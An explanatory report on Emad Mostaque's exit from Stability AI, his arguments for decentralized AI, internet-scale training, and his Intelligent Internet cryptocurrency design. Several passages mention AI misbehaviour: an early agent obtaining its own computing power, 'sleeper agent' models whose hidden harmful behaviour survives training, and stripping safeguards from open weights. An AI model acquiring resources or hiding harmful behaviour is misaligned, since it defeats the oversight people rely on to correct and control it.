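# Emad Mostaque's advocacy of decentralized AI after leaving Stability AI

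## Why did Emad Mostaque leave Stability AI?

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi entrepreneur and former hedge fund manager who co-founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He ran it until March 2024, when he resigned to work on decentralized AI, a loose term for AI that many independent parties jointly train, run, own or govern. He now runs Intelligent Internet, which proposes to fund public AI with a cryptocurrency. Any assessment of him has to consider separately whether his case against concentrated AI is right and whether he can build the alternative. His departure from Stability AI bears on both questions, because he said he left over the concentration of power, while his largest investors and some of his staff blamed his management of the company.

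### Stable Diffusion and who built it

*Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Mostaque came to AI from hedge funds and crypto projects. He and two co-founders incorporated Stability AI in October 2020, and he took 70 percent of the shares, according to *Opinion Addressing Spousal Communications Privilege* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling in a lawsuit between two of the founders. In August 2022, the company released the product that made it well known.

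Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Like other AI models, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. The developer adds random noise to a huge collection of captioned images and adjusts the weights until the model can remove the noise. Using the finished model is called inference. The model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text, until a picture remains. Both training and inference need compute, meaning processing power, usually from specialized chips. The developer pays a large sum for training before anyone can use the model, and inference then adds a small cost for every picture.

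Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, usually called "open source" in the press, which anyone could download, run and modify. This made it popular very quickly but also hard to sell. People could run it on their own graphics cards without paying Stability AI, whereas OpenAI kept the weights of its rival model, DALL-E 2, and could charge for access. Stability AI therefore paid for training but earned nothing from most of the model's use. It tried selling apps and charging other companies to use its models in their software, but one former employee recalled a long period of giving models away and looking for income elsewhere.

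Researchers at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and at Heidelberg University, not Stability AI, wrote the original program behind the model, Latent Diffusion, and then accepted Stability AI's offer of a supercomputer, according to PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023). Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, told Forbes that as far as he knew, Stability AI had not heard of the work when his group created it. Mostaque answered that his company had repeatedly called itself a collaborator on the first release, alongside Ommer's group and the start-up Runway. Both may be right, since Ommer was talking about the invention and Mostaque about the release, but Forbes also found early press releases that omitted the model's origins. Stability AI certainly contributed computing power and publicity.

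### What Mostaque said when he resigned

Stability AI announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and given up his board seat "to pursue decentralized AI". PYMNTS's *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for 'Transparent' AI Governance* dates the announcement to Friday, March 22, 2024. Shan Shan Wong, who ran operations, and Christian Laforte, who ran technology, jointly took over as interim chief executives while the board looked for a permanent one.

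Mostaque argued on X that nobody would beat centralized AI with "more centralised AI", a statement Silicon Republic quoted alongside reports of his quarrels with investors. He said he would now work on the concentration of power in AI. He also said his own shares gave him too much power over Stability AI, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*. He called for more transparent and distributed governance.

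Mostaque gave up less than his remark about his shares suggests. He resigned as CEO and left the board, but the company's announcement did not mention a transfer of shares. A few days later, he told Fortune that he still had majority control.

### The money

*Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), a Fortune investigation based on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents, gives the fullest account of the company's rise and fall. One former employee said that Stability AI had barely enough money to keep going in the summer of 2022. Small investors had recently valued it at $100 million, and it was behind on its payments to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rented it compute. After Stable Diffusion came out, Coatue, a New York hedge fund, agreed within weeks of its first email to invest $50 million at a $500 million valuation. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a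 Silicon Valley firm, joined the deal, which closed on September 19, 2022, with $101 million raised at a $1 billion valuation. The median tech start-up at the same "seed" stage is worth about $12 million.

A year later, Stability AI had nearly run out of money. Forbes obtained an internal forecast from October 2023, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* repeats its main figures, which were $153 million in costs and $11 million in revenue for 2023, and less than $4 million in cash. Compute made up $99 million of the costs, nine times the expected revenue, and wages and operations made up the other $54 million. These were projections, not audited results. The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* gives a deficit of $142 million, which is exactly the projected costs minus the projected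 revenue, so it is probably not separate evidence.

Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave*, which also relies on Forbes, reports that the company had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay its $7 million August bill at the end of October. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Amazon's bills for September and October were still to come. The Decoder puts the total owed to cloud providers at $100 million, far more than these amounts add up to.

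Bloomberg's *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) gives a somewhat lower rate of spending, roughly $8 million a month in October 2023, which would come to $96 million over a year. Part of the gap between that and $153 million may be bills the company was not paying.

Revenue was rising by then. Mostaque wrote in a post, later deleted, that the company had made $1.2 million in August 2023 and was on track for $3 million in November. A forecast from February 2024 put revenue at $5.4 million and costs at $8 million, apparently for a single month. If those numbers are right, the company was still losing money but was much closer to breaking even than it had been in the summer.

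It is unclear how much of this came from AI models. The October forecast for 2024 included $139 million from "managed services", which in practice meant reselling rented compute. One employee told Forbes that these services involved no management. They made up 98 percent of the revenue the company expected, leaving about $3 million for everything else.

### The break with investors

Coatue had doubts about Mostaque before the cash crisis. By the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability AI's board, had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive. Mathews and Garfinkle could not confirm why. Former employees described a business with no structure, where a team might write a marketing strategy one day and do something unrelated the next. Mostaque replied that a defined business strategy would have been "weird" for a deep-technology company so early on.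 He also blamed a clash of cultures and some bad hires of his own.

During 2023 the company tried and failed to raise another large round, at a valuation that Bloomberg reported as about $4 billion, though Mostaque disputes that there were formal valuation talks. Lightspeed then told the leadership that it was surprised by how little cash was left, and that some recent figures were inconsistent with earlier discussions. Inconsistent figures are a more serious complaint than dislike of a founder's style, but Mathews and Garfinkle do not report which figures differed or by how much, so it is hard to weigh.

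Coatue gave up its board seat on October 5, 2023, because the chipmaker Intel was about to invest in Stability AI and Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. In an October 24 letter to the leadership, Coatue called for Mostaque to resign and for the company to negotiate a sale. It also demanded details of what the company had paid him, two other executives, and his wife, Zehra Qureshi, who had been an executive and a director. Mostaque said that the board had always approved such payments. In the same letter, Coatue blamed his leadership for the loss of several senior managers and for the company's weak finances, according to Bergen and Metz. A company spokesperson told them that his leadership had been instrumental to Stability AI's success and that the company was not trying to sell itself. Their sources said it had already approached two other AI companies, Cohere and Jasper.

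Reports differ on how much Intel invested. Bergen and Metz describe a convertible note of just under $50 million, which is a loan that can turn into shares. Forbes later wrote that Intel had invested only $20 million of the reported $50 million. Both reports could be true if Intel committed the full amount but paid only part of it.

Staff kept leaving through the winter, including the core research team behind Stable Diffusion. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the company's audio work, left because he objected to its position on training models with copyrighted material, so his exit doesn't count against Mostaque's management.

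### Forbes's allegations and the Hodes lawsuit

Mostaque's credibility had been in question since June 4, 2023, when Forbes published an investigation based on more than 30 interviews. PetaPixel reported the allegations alongside his replies. Some of the allegations carry much more weight than others.

The one about his education is minor. Forbes reported that he did not hold the Oxford master's degree he had claimed. He answered that he had skipped his graduation ceremony, so that technically he had neither a bachelor's nor a master's degree, and that he had paid £60 to receive both by post. (Oxford grants the MA to its graduates without further study.)

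The claims Mostaque made to investors matter more. Forbes reported that his pitch materials listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners. Three of the four had no record of a partnership, and UNESCO knew only of an early Covid-19 data project. Mostaque's published reply did not address this. He had also spoken of an 80 percent discount from AWS, but a company spokesperson said there was no special deal. Mostaque replied that the two companies had a strategic alliance and that AWS had built a rare dedicated cluster for Stability AI. Midjourney's founder disputed the claim that Stability AI had helped create Midjourney, a competing image generator, saying Mostaque's only contribution was a very small donation. Mostaque said the two had discussed joint products.

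Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder, makes a graver accusation. He sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Mostaque had persuaded him the company was essentially worthless while secretly developing the image generator, according to *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023). Hodes had sold his 15 percent stake to Mostaque in two parts, in October 2021 and May 2022, for a total of $100. A few months after the second sale, investors valued the company at $1 billion. The company called the suit meritless and told the court that Hodes had "seller's remorse", according to *Stability AI CEO Says AI Expert Merely Has 'Seller's Remorse'* (Konnath, 2023). Its defense is helped by the fact that Hodes first asked to leave.

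Hodes filed a second suit in Delaware in January 2024. That September the court dismissed two of his five claims and allowed those for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a claim can survive without proof. Nobody has yet established whether Mostaque deceived Hodes. In June 2026 the two sides were still arguing over which of Mostaque's text messages to his wife he had to hand over, and Laster stated that the ruling made no formal findings of fact.

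### Whether the two explanations conflict

Mostaque accepts much of the criticism of how he ran the business. He told Fortune that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business". The Decoder reported that he also admitted to mistakes in managing the team, said the company had not focused on revenue until late 2023, and called himself "a bit of a weird CEO". In his defense, he pointed out that few two-year-old companies build leading models for several media at once, and that OpenAI had taken seven years and over a billion dollars, with Microsoft's backing.

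Mostaque disputes that anyone forced him out. He told Fortune that he held most of the votes and that there was no mechanism to remove him. Forbes reported that he left only after his backers united against him. Both accounts could be true. A majority of the votes would have let him keep his title, but it could not make anyone lend to Stability, which had unpaid cloud bills and almost no cash, and needed money very soon.

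Mostaque could believe that AI was too centralized and also leave because his company was failing, and the evidence suggests that both were true. But the company's crisis explains the timing much better than his belief does. In October 2023, power over AI was no less concentrated and his majority was no smaller, yet he used that majority to stay. By the time he left in March 2024, he also had far less to give up.

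His beliefs better explain where he went next. He had pitched Stability AI as the open alternative to OpenAI from the start, and had promised AI models for individual nations, which the company never delivered. The October forecast could even be read as supporting his slogan. Stability AI tried to compete with laboratories backed by Microsoft, Amazon or Google by renting the same kind of compute, and it could not pay for it. That is a fair reason to doubt that another small company could win in the same way, but it does not excuse the partnerships that the supposed partners had never heard of, or the year in which nobody concentrated on revenue.

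### Stability AI without him

When he left, Mostaque predicted that the company "will fly" with a good business chief executive. Some insiders told Forbes that it had little chance of surviving without a quick sale or a rescuer. The rescue came in June 2024, when Stability AI appointed Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual-effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive and announced new money from a group that included Coatue and Lightspeed. The two firms returned within months of Mostaque's exit, which suggests that they had objected to him more than to the business.

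Stability AI was still operating in 2026 and still faced lawsuits over its models. Getty Images, which accuses it of copying 12 million pictures for training, has a trial date in January 2028 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2025). A group of artists led by Sarah Andersen, who brought the first copyright suit against generative AI companies, has a hearing in February 2027 that could decide the case without a trial (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies*, 2026). In July 2026, new plaintiffs joined a class action against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that people had used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children (Huo, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

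Mostaque was right that Stability AI could survive without him. To thrive, it would have to earn more than it spends, and it will not know the full cost of the models it trained under him until the courts have ruled on them.

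## What does Mostaque mean by decentralized AI, and could it rival the large labs?

The phrase "decentralized AI" covers four arrangements. Many parties can train a model together, run a finished model on their own machines, own it jointly, or govern it jointly by deciding what data it learns from and what rules it follows. A project can have one of these without the rest. Meta has published the weights of its Llama language models, so anyone can run one, but Meta alone trained them and picked the data. Marin, a research project, began training a 535-billion-parameter language model in September 2026 with its code, experiments and logs open to the public, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). But a single foundation, that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife Lori, donated the compute.

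Mostaque wants the public to operate, own and govern AI, and cares much less about decentralizing its training. By mid-2024 he preferred the term "distributed AI", meaning that people widely use open models even if a few large companies train the base models (general models that others adapt). His case therefore depends less on whether volunteers can train a model as good as OpenAI's than his slogan about centralized AI suggests.

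### The argument about power

Mostaque expects people to depend on AI to teach children, manage health and advise governments, and he thinks a handful of suppliers would then have far too much influence. In April 2024, weeks after he left Stability AI, he said of OpenAI that "there's clearly no governance", as Axios' *Decentralizers look to break giants' hold over AI* reported.

He also objects that outsiders cannot see what goes into the models. This is true even of many open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, he pointed to Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behavior that later training fails to remove. A model can also reflect its maker's values without any sabotage. Chinese, Californian and Muslim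 ideas of ethics differ, he said, and a company that depends on advertising has a reason to make its AI manipulative. Parents ask to see a teacher's CV, and he thinks they will want similar information about an AI that spends hours a day with their child.

The third step concerns governments. "Once a government embraces centralized technology, it's very hard to decentralize it," he said in the remarks Axios reported, so he called for "a national model for every country, owned by the people of that country", which would reflect local knowledge and culture. Later that year he told a conference in Johannesburg that every country should have its own supercomputer and fully open datasets, according to South Africa Today's *Unleashing the power of decentralised AI*. He thinks a model built for Bulgarian cancer research, for example, would help Bulgaria's health system more than a general American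 model.

His argument has changed little since, though his language has become grander. Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* warns of a "Great Race" toward monolithic AI controlled by a few companies, and of a society that gives up its agency for comfort. In a talk in Copenhagen in August 2026, he defined sovereignty as the ability to resist power.

The first two steps are reasonable, but national ownership doesn't follow from them. A country could reduce its dependence by buying from several suppliers and keeping the right to switch. A national model could also move power from a company to a government, which might be worse for the people living under it. Mostaque doesn't have much trust in governments either, and his more recent plan is meant to bypass them. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that governments "won't know what to do" and that private companies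 have the wrong incentives (Shapira, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*). He proposes "state champions", local companies that would run the AI like a utility and in which every citizen would own shares.

### Schelling AI

Mostaque first called his new venture Schelling AI, after the Schelling point, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is a choice that lets people coordinate without communicating. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but cannot contact each other will probably both go to the most obvious landmark, because each expects the other to do the same.

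In The Sequence's *Emad Mostaque -Stability AI, Schelling AI- About Open and Decentralized AI*, Mostaque was most interested in how Bitcoin pays for computing. Bitcoin gives new coins to people who run the machines that secure its ledger, and this has attracted an enormous amount of specialized hardware without a central buyer. He put its energy use at 160 terawatt-hours, compared with roughly 350 for all the world's data centers. He argued that a similar incentive might pay for open models that as many people as possible would own and govern.

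Mostaque said that the rest of the crypto industry perhaps deserved its bad reputation, and that too many projects pursued decentralization for its own sake and relied on speculation. He doubted that any existing ledger was fit to coordinate AI in health, education or government.

Mostaque stopped using the Schelling name before the end of 2024. In August, Diamandis (2024), in *moonshots ep114 emad mostaque how to think about ai transcript*, introduced him as the founder of Schelling Point, and the Johannesburg conference billed him as chief executive of Schelling AI. By December 25, when The Cognitive Revolution released its interview, he was founder of the Intelligent Internet. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, dates the Intelligent Internet to April 1, 2024, based only on the creation date of its X account, which he may have renamed later. The new project kept the idea of a cryptocurrency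 that pays for public AI.

### What he conceded

The Sequence interview is the most useful statement of his technical views, partly because he reveals so much in it. It is undated, but he probably gave it in the summer of 2024, because he refers to his essay *How to Think About AI*, which Diamandis described that August as just out.

Decentralized training of full models, he said, "will always lag behind centralised clusters due to communication overhead". He also said that closed models will always outperform open ones, since a company can take any open model and add private data to it. Digging into the field had moved him away from decentralized AI and toward distributed AI. (He did not drop the old label in public. His talk at an Ethereum conference that November was called *Open + Decentralized AI*.)

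Mostaque's case for decentralized AI rests on what people can do with an existing base model. They can fine-tune it, or train it further on specialized data, with a small fraction of the original compute. He said volunteers had already fine-tuned versions of LLaMA that beat the originals. He also expected better data to matter more than size. Giant supercomputers had made up for poor data in early models, but smaller models trained on good data were starting to beat larger ones. Finally, he argued that many users do not need the best model. He borrowed the term "satisficing", which means that people stop looking once something is good enough, and thought small models on phones and laptops were already good enough for many tasks. He predicted that a few large companies would supply base models as infrastructure, and that swarms of people and later AI agents would improve them.

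This plan is much more practical than training a rival to GPT from scratch on home computers, but it brings back the dependence he complains of. A country that fine-tunes somebody else's model inherits whatever its developer put in, and if Mostaque is right about sleeper agents, fine-tuning will not remove it. The supply of open models is also uncertain, because a company that releases one for competitive reasons can stop when those reasons no longer apply. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his board that he wanted to release an open language model "before Stability or someone else does". He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding, according to an email from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, quoted by Willison (2026).

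By the end of 2024, Mostaque had a partial answer to decentralized AI's dependence on private labs. He described a design to The Cognitive Revolution in which national or international "hypernodes" would perform the large training runs on open data, smaller centers would adapt the results, and personal assistants would run on people's own devices. This would remove the dependence only if someone paid for the hypernodes.

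### Why distance slows training

Communication overhead is the time that machines spend exchanging results instead of computing. Suppose several home computers are training a model with one billion parameters, each on its own share of the data. After every batch of data, each computer has to send the others its proposed change to every parameter. At 32 bits per parameter, that is 32 billion bits. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second, so sending the changes takes about nine minutes. Receiving the others' changes takes about nine more if downloads run at the same speed. Over 100,000 batches, the computers would spend almost three and a half years on communication alone. Data center links carry hundreds of billions of bits per second and would finish each exchange in a fraction of a second.

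The problem grows with model size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the source of the upload speed above, calculates that the same method would take 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters.

Engineers now reduce this delay with methods such as DiLoCo. It lets each machine process up to 500 batches before sending updates to the others, with a small loss of quality. In the example, that cuts the time from three and a half years to about two and a half days. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 reduces it further, to around seven hours. Machines can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

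These savings make training less effective for the same compute, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight under DiLoCo does about as much harm as losing a third of the compute, according to Epoch AI, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times the compute of a centralized run. *SPICE* (2026) reports that training improves when each machine sends fewer numbers to more of its peers, and that it deteriorates less as the number of machines grows.

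### How large the internet runs have become

A standard estimate of training compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is six times a model's parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. For Marin, only the 23 billion parameters active for any one token count. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and lists it as the largest known training run.

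| Run | Machines | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 48 chips in five data centers | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times more |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 nodes, mostly consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times more |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 peers with at least eight chips each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times more |
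| Marin (planned) | One donor's gift | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times more |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the three internet runs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed the exchanges more than 146-fold and let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave. To deal with cheats and freeloaders, a validator measured how much each participant's contribution reduced the model's errors on sample data, and gave a negative score to anyone who seemed not to have trained on their assigned data. The scoring ran on a blockchain called Bittensor, so Covenant is a working example of something close to Mostaque's Bitcoin idea. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B.

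But Llama 2 came out in 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Spare home computers could not have trained it either, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Orion-100B, which the same article calls the largest decentralized run ever announced, is the largest only by parameter count. Its developers stopped it after about two days because of the cost, when it had used roughly one seven-hundredth of the compute that Covenant used.

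Pluralis-8B is much smaller than Covenant but closer to the popular idea of decentralized training. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven stages so that a consumer graphics card needed to hold only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, yet the run reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized one. Participants shared the training but little of the governance, because Pluralis Research, the company behind the model, kept control of admission through a single gatekeeper program that approved every machine.

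So far Mostaque was right that such training would lag, though communication may not be what limits it in the long run. Epoch AI thinks engineers can probably solve the bandwidth problem even for frontier-sized models, but it doubts that anyone will gather enough machines. Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, they would meet in 2031, about five and a half years after Epoch AI published the estimate in December 2025. It thinks the rapid growth could last another three to six years, judging by the size that two earlier networks reached. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent for Mostaque, since its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy AI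 hardware for a training run several times larger than Grok 4's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, agrees that decentralized runs will probably never match the frontier but could become far larger than they are now.

### The gap between open and closed models

Since Mostaque expects other people to train the base models, the gap between open and closed models matters more to his plan than the size of training runs over the internet. His argument that closed models will always be ahead doesn't establish whether the gap is a month or five years. He told Shapira in 2026 that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, had reached the level of the best models of the previous summer. That would put the gap at about a year or less. But he has an interest in the gap being small, and a model can match last year's best models on tests without matching them in practical use.

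Price is the strongest part of Mostaque's case, and it doesn't require open models to become as capable as the large labs' models. In a May interview, *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), he said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million tokens, while the latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, cost 50 cents. Few schools or clinics will pay 60 times as much for a better model if the cheaper one meets their needs.

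His forecast about compute did worse. In the Sequence interview, he thought the next generation of models would probably not need exponentially more compute, but the labs used it anyway. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In his defense, "needed" is ambiguous. Small models have improved enough that matching last year's frontier takes far less compute than reaching it did, but getting there first still seems to take a great deal more. He has since gone further, telling Shapira that the compute that already exists is enough to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

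### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open-weight models is that their release is permanent. If a closed model turns out to help people make weapons or break into computers, its owner can fix it, ban the users or switch it off. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards with some fine-tuning and run it where nobody is watching. Training over the internet would add to the problem. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on governments being able to find the large data centers where companies train models.

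Mostaque replies that secrecy is more dangerous. He told The Sequence that people are held accountable when everyone checks on everyone else. He wants developers to publish their data as well as their weights, so that outsiders can look for poisoning and bias. He also thinks having a variety of models is safer than having a few. He considers closed models not very secure as it is, and told Shapira that a well-known hacker breaks the safeguards of new models within seconds.

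Openness helps against hidden flaws and against companies that abuse their position. It does much less against someone who downloads a sound model to do harm. Mostaque's belief that superintelligence needs little compute makes this problem worse for his case, because public weights on modest hardware could then be enough for a disaster. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, on the risk of AI running out of control, he was probably less worried about the labs than about "some of the decentralized stuff", and mentioned an early AI agent that could obtain its own computing power.

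The Agora design is one possible compromise. No participant ever holds the full weights, so the participants could in principle refuse to run the model for a dangerous user. But people could not download the model and run it themselves, which was a main attraction of Stable Diffusion.

Mostaque takes the danger seriously. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 50 percent. This number is probably best read as a statement of alarm, because he has kept it while changing the period it covers. In December 2024 the period was indefinite. In September 2025 it was two to three decades, according to IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque*. He still said 50 percent in 2026, when he told Shapira that the decisive period was "around about now to the next few years".

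He supports open AI despite this estimate because he thinks humanity's chances are even worse without AI to help it. He told Shapira that an open system to advise governments, together with free AI for everyone, would probably give people "a better chance at surviving", but he did not say how much better.

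## How would the Intelligent Internet work, and who would control it?

According to IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*, Mostaque published the design of the Intelligent Internet and its cryptocurrency on July 24, 2025, in a technical whitepaper and a one-page summary. The summary, *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)*, has four steps: build a "Bitcoin for the Intelligence Age", use it to give everyone an AI of their own, let those AIs coordinate large projects, and base them all on open data that anyone can check. The whitepaper describes a network that was planned but not yet running.

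### The ledger and its three layers

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers hold identical copies of, so no single owner can secretly change it. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks. Each block contains a short fingerprint, or hash, of the previous one, so altering an old block would invalidate all the later ones. Bitcoin lets anyone compete to add a block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of electricity. In the whitepaper, Mostaque replaces this open competition with a vote among a small group of licensed validators, the computers that approve new blocks.

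His network has three layers. The Foundation layer is a single global ledger. It records payments in Foundation Coins (FC) and stores hashes of accounts, datasets and AI models, which let anyone check that a file is the one its developer registered. Each country has a Culture layer with its own currency (Culture Credits) and rules, such as keeping medical records inside the country. The Personal layer is the user's phone or computer, which holds private data and runs II-Agent, the open-source assistant that every user would get. The agent routes each request to a small model on the device, a national cluster, or a commercial model that the user pays for separately.

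A company or institution called a National Champion runs the cluster. It helps validate the global ledger, operates the national layer, and gives every citizen a daily quota of free AI use, which Mostaque calls Universal AI. People sign up by creating a cryptographic key on their device, with no identity check. They get a larger quota if they prove they are human, lend out their device's spare computing power, or link a paid account with another AI provider.

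Mostaque does not give the size of the quota, so nobody can say what it would cost. At the 50 cents per million tokens he has quoted for DeepSeek's model, a quota of 100,000 tokens a day would cost five cents a day per person, or about $120 million a year for a country of 6.5 million people, roughly the size of Bulgaria.

### From useful work to new coins

The Proof-of-Benefit rule connects this service to the currency. For example, if Bulgaria's Champion answers a batch of questions from citizens, its software issues a receipt with a hash of the inputs and outputs, the type of work, a score from an automatic test, the Champion's identity and the time. Mostaque recognizes four types of work at launch: answering requests, training or fine-tuning models, preparing data, and coordinating teams of agents.

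The Champions take turns proposing blocks. Each proposer combines the pending payments with exactly one receipt and sends the block to the others, who check that the score reaches the minimum for that type of work. Some also sample random pieces of the underlying files to make sure the files exist. Each Champion has deposited a stake, which it can lose for misconduct. Once validators holding two-thirds of the total stake have signed, the block is final and the network creates new coins. A block without a good enough receipt is invalid and creates no coins.

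Nobody has to repeat the work before the vote. A validator who suspects fraud can file a dispute afterwards, and the accused Champion then has to disclose its files. AI agents called Sentinels rerun the test. If they confirm the fraud, the network destroys the reward, takes part of the Champion's stake and revokes its license.

Whoever sets the minimum scores effectively decides what counts as a benefit. The first minimums take effect when the network launches, and Mostaque does not say who chooses them. A fifteen-seat Oracle Council can later change them or add new types of work with ten votes.

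Any computer can check a solution to Bitcoin's useless puzzle almost instantly, but useful AI work is much harder to check. Covenant-72B's validator could measure the model's errors, but there is no comparably quick test of whether an answer helped a patient. For agent projects, Mostaque bases the score on speed, accuracy and efficient use of resources, and a project qualifies only if it has at least three parallel parts. An operator could therefore split one simple task into three and still get a genuine receipt.

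Such a receipt proves that a computer did some work to a certain standard, but not that anyone benefited. A Champion could create thousands of accounts, have software ask questions from them, and answer every question correctly. The receipts would pass even though no person had benefited.

Every block also earns the same reward, whatever the work was worth. With a block every five minutes, the network could reward only 288 receipts a day, and a month spent training a cancer model might earn as much as a batch of chat answers. In a September 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, Mostaque said that Champions would mine more coins if they installed more chips, but the whitepaper has no such rule. Champions propose blocks in rotation, and Mostaque doesn't explain how they would choose among the available receipts, so each might choose its own receipts.

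### Twenty-one million coins

Mostaque copied the coin's supply schedule from Bitcoin. The first 210,000 blocks create 50 coins each, or 10.5 million in total. The reward then halves every 210,000 blocks, so the next period adds 5.25 million coins, and the total supply approaches 21 million, twice the amount from the first period.

Mostaque also writes that the reward halves twice as fast as Bitcoin's, and that slightly more than 99 percent of the coins will be in circulation after about twelve years. Both rewards halve every 210,000 blocks, so the first claim is true only in calendar time, and only if blocks arrive every five minutes instead of Bitcoin's ten. The whitepaper gives no block time. The share of coins issued would be 98.4 percent after six halving periods and 99.2 percent after seven. Seven periods are 1.47 million blocks, so the twelve-year claim requires a block about every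 4.3 minutes.

| Time between blocks | Reward halves every | Coins issued after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (Bitcoin) | 4 years | 87.5% |
| 5 minutes | 2 years | 98.4% |
| 4.3 minutes | 1.7 years | 99.2% |

The missing block time matters more than the trivial difference between 4.3 and five minutes. Bitcoin makes its puzzle harder when blocks come too quickly. Mostaque's network has no puzzle to adjust, and he requires connections fast enough for the Champions to agree within a second. At one block per second, 99 percent of all coins would exist after 17 days.

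Mostaque says he chose the faster schedule so that broad ownership could form before better hardware widened inequality. The schedule seems more likely to concentrate ownership. At five minutes per block, the network would create half of all the coins it will ever have in its first two years, and they would go to the treasury and however few Champions had joined by then.

### How coin sales would pay for public computing

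Mostaque makes the case for a new currency in his book *The Last Economy*, published in August 2025, and explained his reasoning to The Cognitive Revolution. Most people get money by selling their labor, he argues, so if AI does the same work for less, wages will fall, and so will the income taxes that might have paid for a basic income. He put the cost of even a poverty-level income for Americans at about $5 trillion a year, while all American companies pay roughly $900 billion in tax. He didn't think shares in AI companies would be enough either. If OpenAI were worth $100 trillion and Americans owned a tenth of it, a 5 percent dividend would give each of them about $1,500 a year.

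The dividend calculation is right, but it assumes that the public owns a tenth of one company. A country with a $100 trillion company would also have far more to tax than the United States has now. Mostaque expects AI companies to reinvest so much that they never report a profit. That is a good reason not to rely on profit taxes, but governments can also tax sales, wealth or computing power.

Mostaque would rather fund public computing through the demand for cryptocurrency. By his figures, $160 billion had gone into crypto that year, while OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors had made about $20 billion. All the proceeds from selling Foundation Coins would pay for public computing. *Moonshots EP 184*, an unsigned podcast summary, also reports this promise. Buyers could direct their money to cancer or Alzheimer's research, for example, and see how many people it had helped. He would like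 to add a second currency that people receive for being human, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he hadn't quite figured that part out.

The whitepaper promises much less. An undecided share of each block reward goes to a treasury, which destroys some of the coins and awards the rest as grants for datasets, training, infrastructure and software. No rule requires the Champions to spend what they keep on research. When one investor later sells a coin to another, the seller keeps the money.

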